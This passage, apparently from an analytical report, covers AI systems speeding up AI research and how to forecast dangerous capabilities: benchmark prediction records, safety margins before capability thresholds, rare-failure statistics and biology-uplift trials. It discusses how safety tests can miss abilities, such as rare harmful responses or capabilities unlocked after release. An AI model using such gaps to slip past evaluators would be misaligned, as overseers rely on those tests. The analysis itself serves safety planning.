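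These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative. This kind of search is also unusually favourable, because the score measures exactly what the researchers want, which is faster code that still passes the checks. Every extra attempt therefore has some chance of producing a real improvement.

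A second trial was much more open-ended. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents how a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from zero, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, or roughly $22 an hour.

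But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents were very good at raising the score on small models, which was an imperfect guide to what would work on large ones. The dish tests that picked out halicin had the same weakness. People had also chosen the agents' problem and written the scoring rules.

Models are still weaker at deciding what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. A judging model, which knew how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from the previous November. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In Hong's tests, models also reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and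 preferred their own output to better human work. A search that relies on models to judge its results could therefore keep the wrong candidates.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

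Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can check the calculation on the index but have to trust METR about the rest. METR was open about this and took no payment, so its judgment deserves some weight, mainly on the direction of the change.

Whether AI caused the speed-up is less certain. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Tadepalli replies that computing power for experiments also matters. If AI lets researchers write and launch more experiments, the company has good reason to buy more computing power to run them. He uses a model in which

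$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. If $C$ stays fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If $C$ doubles as well, labour only has to double. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own contribution falls below half once the extra computing power is counted separately.

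Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also starts from the need to test ideas but draws a more dramatic conclusion. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. She thinks the increase needed now may be nearer ten times, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, up from a median of four in a March survey. People tend to overestimate such gains, and Anthropic thought the March figure was somewhat too high.

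Tadepalli and Cotra disagree partly about how to divide credit between AI and chips, since AI can make extra experiments worth running even if buying more chips makes them possible. Tadepalli's point is still useful for forecasting. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company's computing budget gives some indication of how fast it can search, and outsiders have a better chance of estimating that budget than of learning what its researchers have found.

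### More trials and shorter warnings

Running more experiments should make the overall trend smoother. Suppose a company makes four important finds in an average year. Under a Poisson model, the yearly total has a standard deviation of two, or half the average. With ten times as many equally good trials, the company would average 40 finds a year with a standard deviation of about six, or 16% of the average. A forecaster could then predict the year's progress much more accurately.

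The same change leaves less time to prepare for each find, because the average gap between finds falls from three months to nine days. Early signs would also give less notice. Snell and colleagues achieved a fourfold lead in compute on some tests. That lead lasts about five months if algorithms improve sixfold a year and compute keeps growing at its recent rate, and less than three months if everything goes twice as fast.

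The smoothing also depends on the trials being fairly independent. Thousands of copies of one model may propose much the same ideas and miss the same alternatives, in which case ten times as many trials would add far less than ten times the information. A jump could also follow a long smooth trend if one new method suddenly made many related ideas work at once, much as chlorpromazine helped to set off the cluster of psychiatric drugs in the 1950s.

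People outside the companies have even less warning, because they see only the models that companies release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models in Anthropic's index could be explained by a single step up at Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress afterwards. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule that explanation out. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an experienced forecaster of AI progress, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

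The delay can last for months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgment on 5 November, nearly four months later.

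## What this means for forecasting dangerous capabilities

Outsiders often learn of a new ability weeks or months late, so governments and companies have to rely partly on forecasts. Since 2021, people have been making predictions about AI benchmarks for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate the predictions were.

### Five years of predictions

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four summers. The forecasters did poorly in the first year and underestimated progress, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Around the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, predicted scores on five other benchmarks a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with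 the results.

| Forecast for | Benchmark | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2022 | MMLU (academic and professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| June 2022 | Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| June 2022 | CIFAR-10 (recognising deliberately distorted images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| End of 2025 | RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
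| End of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| End of 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| End of 2025 | OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| End of 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Seven of the nine results were above the forecast. If forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, at least seven underestimates would happen about 9% of the time, so the count alone is only modest evidence of bias. The largest error was on MATH, where Google's Minerva model set the record on the day the forecasts closed. If they had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high.

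A 2022 forecasting tournament gives stronger evidence that people underestimated AI. The 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of accurate prediction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists gave the actual outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance. Participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture by 2024 than the world achieved.

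Later forecasts were better. The June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own predicted range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The 2025 survey was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too high on one. But half of its participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the smaller errors may be due as much to who chose to answer as to better forecasting.

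The forecasts for 2026 are harder to judge because METR's tests have changed. In January Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, and in March she raised this to a guess of over 100 hours. In November Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. Although the tasks differ, her first forecast now looks better than her revision. Other people underestimated progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May that asked how long a task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3 to 3.5 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

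Forecasters in the 2025 survey did worst on two questions directly related to danger. They underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points, and their median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting high cyber scores and did not expect models to give non-experts much help with weapons. They gave chances of 60% and 65% to higher ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy, which also happened. If all three probabilities had been right and the events independent, all three would have happened about 12% of the time, so these results are only weak evidence that people underestimate dangerous abilities in particular.

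Outside benchmarks, forecasters made large errors in both directions. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra scored her own survey answers and found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

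Forecasts of how much useful work AI can do may also be too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is partly due to office work being messier than benchmark tasks, so a forecaster of dangerous capabilities would need to know which of the two an attack resembles.

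Simple extrapolation is hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat the rule either. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which favours extrapolation, but the result is still a good reason to start with a trend.

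*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, giving more weight to people who have predicted well. These tournaments would help with near-term warnings, but they probably wouldn't settle disagreements about the distant future, because forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term catastrophe.

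### AI systems as forecasters

People who struggle to predict scientific advances may not yet be able to rely on AI to do it for them. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions built from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. On events after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time, but it correctly judged whether a stated advance would happen only 49% of the time. None of the six models scored above 53% on that task, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%.

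All six models also dated the advances too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months. The test's design explains part of this error. Every advance the models were asked to date had happened by March 2026, so a guess could be years too late but rarely more than a few months too early. The near-chance results on whether an advance would happen don't have this problem, but they are a poor guide to forecasts of general progress because the questions were very specific. One asked whether researchers would find that a certain kind of opioid compound strengthened painkillers in mice without worsening their effects on breathing.

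AI does much better on ordinary forecasting questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on one standard benchmark, though it trailed prediction markets on a harder one. The models Wu and colleagues tested are also no longer the best available. Even so, anyone who wants to use AI to warn of dangerous advances should first check its record on questions about such advances.

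### A margin for early arrivals

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. To estimate how much time is left before a model reaches one, a forecaster can start with the trend, allow for a model that arrives ahead of it, and then subtract the time that testing and safeguards will take:

$$\text{time to spare} = T - d - (i + s).$$

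Here $T$ is the number of months until the trend reaches the threshold, $d$ is how many months ahead of trend a model might be, $i$ is the interval between tests, and $s$ is the time it takes to build the safeguards.

Suppose the trend will reach a threshold in 12 months, but the next important model is seven months ahead of the trend, about as far as Mythos Preview was in cybersecurity. That model crosses the threshold in month five. Suppose also that the company tests its models every three months and has just finished a round. If it starts work on safeguards after the next round, in month three, and they take four months, they will be ready in month seven. That is two months too late, even though the company forecast the trend accurately.

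This calculation assumes that the tests in month three give some warning of an ability the model will not fully have until month five. If the tests detect the ability only after the model has crossed the threshold, the company learns of it in month six and finishes the safeguards in month ten, five months late. If the company started work immediately, it would finish the safeguards in month four, a month early.

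The hardest number to choose is $d$. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Mythos Preview's lead was 3 to 13 months, but this describes the uncertainty about one model. It doesn't give a range for the next model, because that depends on how widely models differ. To estimate that range, a forecaster would have to measure how far each earlier model was above or below the trend that people could have drawn before it appeared.

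A forecaster with measurements for ten models could set the margin $d$ equal to the largest lead among them. If leads are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the next model's lead will exceed $d$, and a 29% chance that at least one of the next four will. A company that releases several models a year should therefore expect a lead larger than $d$ fairly soon.

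The trend itself can also change. A threshold six points above today's level on the Epoch Capabilities Index would take 12 months to reach at the pace before reasoning models, but about five months at the pace that followed. One strong model isn't enough to confirm such a change. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats two models above expectations as normal variation, and says that another soon afterwards prompted a larger update. If half of all models land above the trend, three in a row will do so by chance one time in eight, so it makes sense to increase the margin before the evidence for a new trend is conclusive.

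The scale used to measure capability can itself change. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models on METR's original time-horizon test and its January 2026 update. On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a sixteenfold increase on the new one. Models could therefore reach the same threshold at different dates on the two versions. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raised models' horizons by 28–47%. At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update, models would then reach a given horizon between five weeks and two months earlier.

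### Abilities found after release

If a drug's side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a Phase 3 trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no cases. Doctors may see the first case only after approval, when far more people take the drug. Some effects also take time to appear, as hair colour changes did in patients taking verubecestat.

AI developers face the same problem with behaviour that occurs rarely. Suppose testers run $n$ independent trials and see no harmful response. The highest rate $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with this result is the one that would produce no events 5% of the time:

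$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials with no harmful response, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 10,000 harmful responses in a million similar requests. To limit the rate to one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million trials without one.

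The approximation is less accurate for small samples, but the upper limits are then so high that the error hardly matters. A model that failed all ten attempts at one of AISI's simulated networks could still have a success rate of about 26%, which is high enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The trials must also be independent. Testers who reword 20 prompts in 50 ways each have 1,000 trials, but if the rewording makes no difference to the outcome, those trials provide no more information than 20 would. With no events in 20 trials, the upper limit is about 14%.

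Testers can learn more from a small sample of prompts by estimating how likely each one is to produce a harmful response. Jones and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, even when the probability is far too small for the response to appear in an ordinary test. The highest probability in a sample rises in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. They use extreme value statistics to extend this pattern from a small test set to the much larger number of prompts that users will send. Their forecasts worked for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, on up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

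This is a clear improvement on counting failures, much as partial credit improves on all-or-nothing scoring. It still assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. A determined attacker will look for prompts that the testers did not think of, and no statistical method can estimate how well those will work from a sample that leaves them out.

Many late discoveries in AI are of this second kind. Step-by-step prompting, for example, brought out an ability that models already had but nobody had known how to use. Software that lets a model search, use tools and combine several answers can make a similar difference. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that, for models competing in forecasting tournaments, good software of this kind is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying model. If something similar were true of a dangerous skill, a company that tested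 only the bare model would have a safety margin about nine months shorter than it thought.

A company can add filters to a model it runs on its own computers, or withdraw it, much as a regulator can withdraw a drug. But it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Developers who plan to release a model for download therefore have more reason to test it with extra training and the best available tools, and to leave a safety margin for methods that outsiders will discover later.

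### Biology scores and biological danger

Even when a test reveals everything a model knows, it may not show how much that knowledge would help someone do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by Hong and colleagues (a different Hong from the Epoch AI researcher), reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

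The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn beginners into capable virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Only about nine people completed the tasks, too few to show even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also tested only novices, so it provides little evidence about what AI could do for a trained biologist.

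Yet OpenAI raised its risk rating for these weapons during 2025. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the standard for the higher rating, which includes giving meaningful help to people with basic training in biology. GPT-5.2 came out after the trial, so this does not contradict the trial's result. But the rating depends on a company's judgement about what its test results mean, while the trial measured what people managed to do. Drug researchers found the same gap between test results and practical outcomes with verubecestat, which blocked its target but did not help patients.

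Trials with people are the better test, but they are slow. By November 2026, when Anthropic had to judge a much stronger model, the models in the novice trial were more than a year old. Anthropic's policy has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in September, and judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

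Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but he doubted that Anthropic's tests would detect a step change in advance. The history of exploit writing gives his doubt some support, because the very low scores of earlier models did not show how much better Mythos Preview would be. A test that finds one model below a threshold helps forecast the next model only if scores rise gradually towards the threshold and researchers know how a higher score translates into real harm. In biology, they do not understand the link between scores and harm well.

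Some test results would change forecasts more than others. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters how different results would change their estimate of the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median estimates would rise to 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. If AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, the estimates would change little, because many of the forecasters already expected this by 2027. Before building a biology test, developers could ask how its results would change forecasts, and avoid spending months on a test that wouldn't change anyone's.

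### Observed ability and expected ability

A company can strengthen its safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a threshold, or when it expects a model to reach one. Anthropic's rules on AI research include both triggers, and the threshold is AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents that appeared a day apart in November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, Anthropic told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because only the first was limited to a single model.

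If Anthropic had relied only on the observed ability of a released model, it would not yet have reached the threshold. The company in the invented example would also have been in time if it had acted on its forecast instead of waiting for a test. The main advantage of using expected ability as a trigger is that it leaves time to put safeguards in place, which takes months.

The main weakness of relying on expectations is that outsiders can't easily check them. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a published test, but an expectation depends on private evidence and on how people interpret it. METR saw much of Anthropic's evidence on research speed and reported that a good deal of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about them. A company under commercial pressure could choose the most convenient interpretation. Rules based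 on tests can change too. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, so nobody could score the survey's forecast about it.

Companies should probably use whichever trigger comes first, as Anthropic's rule does, and publish any forecast they base a decision on. Outsiders could then score those forecasts the same way as the ones from 2021.

### The costs of being early and late

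Acting early has a definite cost. Filters block some harmless requests, a delayed model earns nothing, and defenders have to wait for tools that would help them. Acting late costs nothing if the model turns out to be harmless, but may cost a great deal if it isn't. If $C$ is the cost of acting now, $L$ is the loss that acting would prevent if the model is dangerous, and $p$ is the chance that it is, then acting early is worthwhile when

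$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose a two-month delay would cost a company and its customers $50 million, while releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause $1 billion of preventable harm. The company should then delay if there is more than a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, even if it thinks the model is probably safe.

The forecasters' record also matters when applying the inequality. A 30% forecast, like the one for OpenAI's weapons rating, would have been more than enough to justify the delay, even though the median forecaster thought the event unlikely. But the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for a mathematical gold medal would have fallen below the 5% threshold. People who have often given low probabilities to advances that then happened should not wait for their own estimate to reach that threshold.

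Real cases are harder because nobody knows $L$ to within a factor of ten, and the company bears most of $C$ while other people suffer most of $L$. A company that makes this calculation for itself will tend to act too late. A regulator may have the opposite bias, because the public will notice a disaster the regulator allowed but not the benefits of a model it held back. Repeated false alarms would also make later warnings less persuasive.

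Some early precautions burden users more than others. Designing filters, training staff and arranging access for trusted defenders take months but hardly restrict anyone, so a company can start them on a fairly weak forecast. Blocking requests or withholding a model burdens users much more, so a company should do so only when the probability of danger is higher. It can still reverse either decision if later tests are reassuring. A company cannot reverse publishing a model for anyone to download, so the case for waiting is strongest before that decision.
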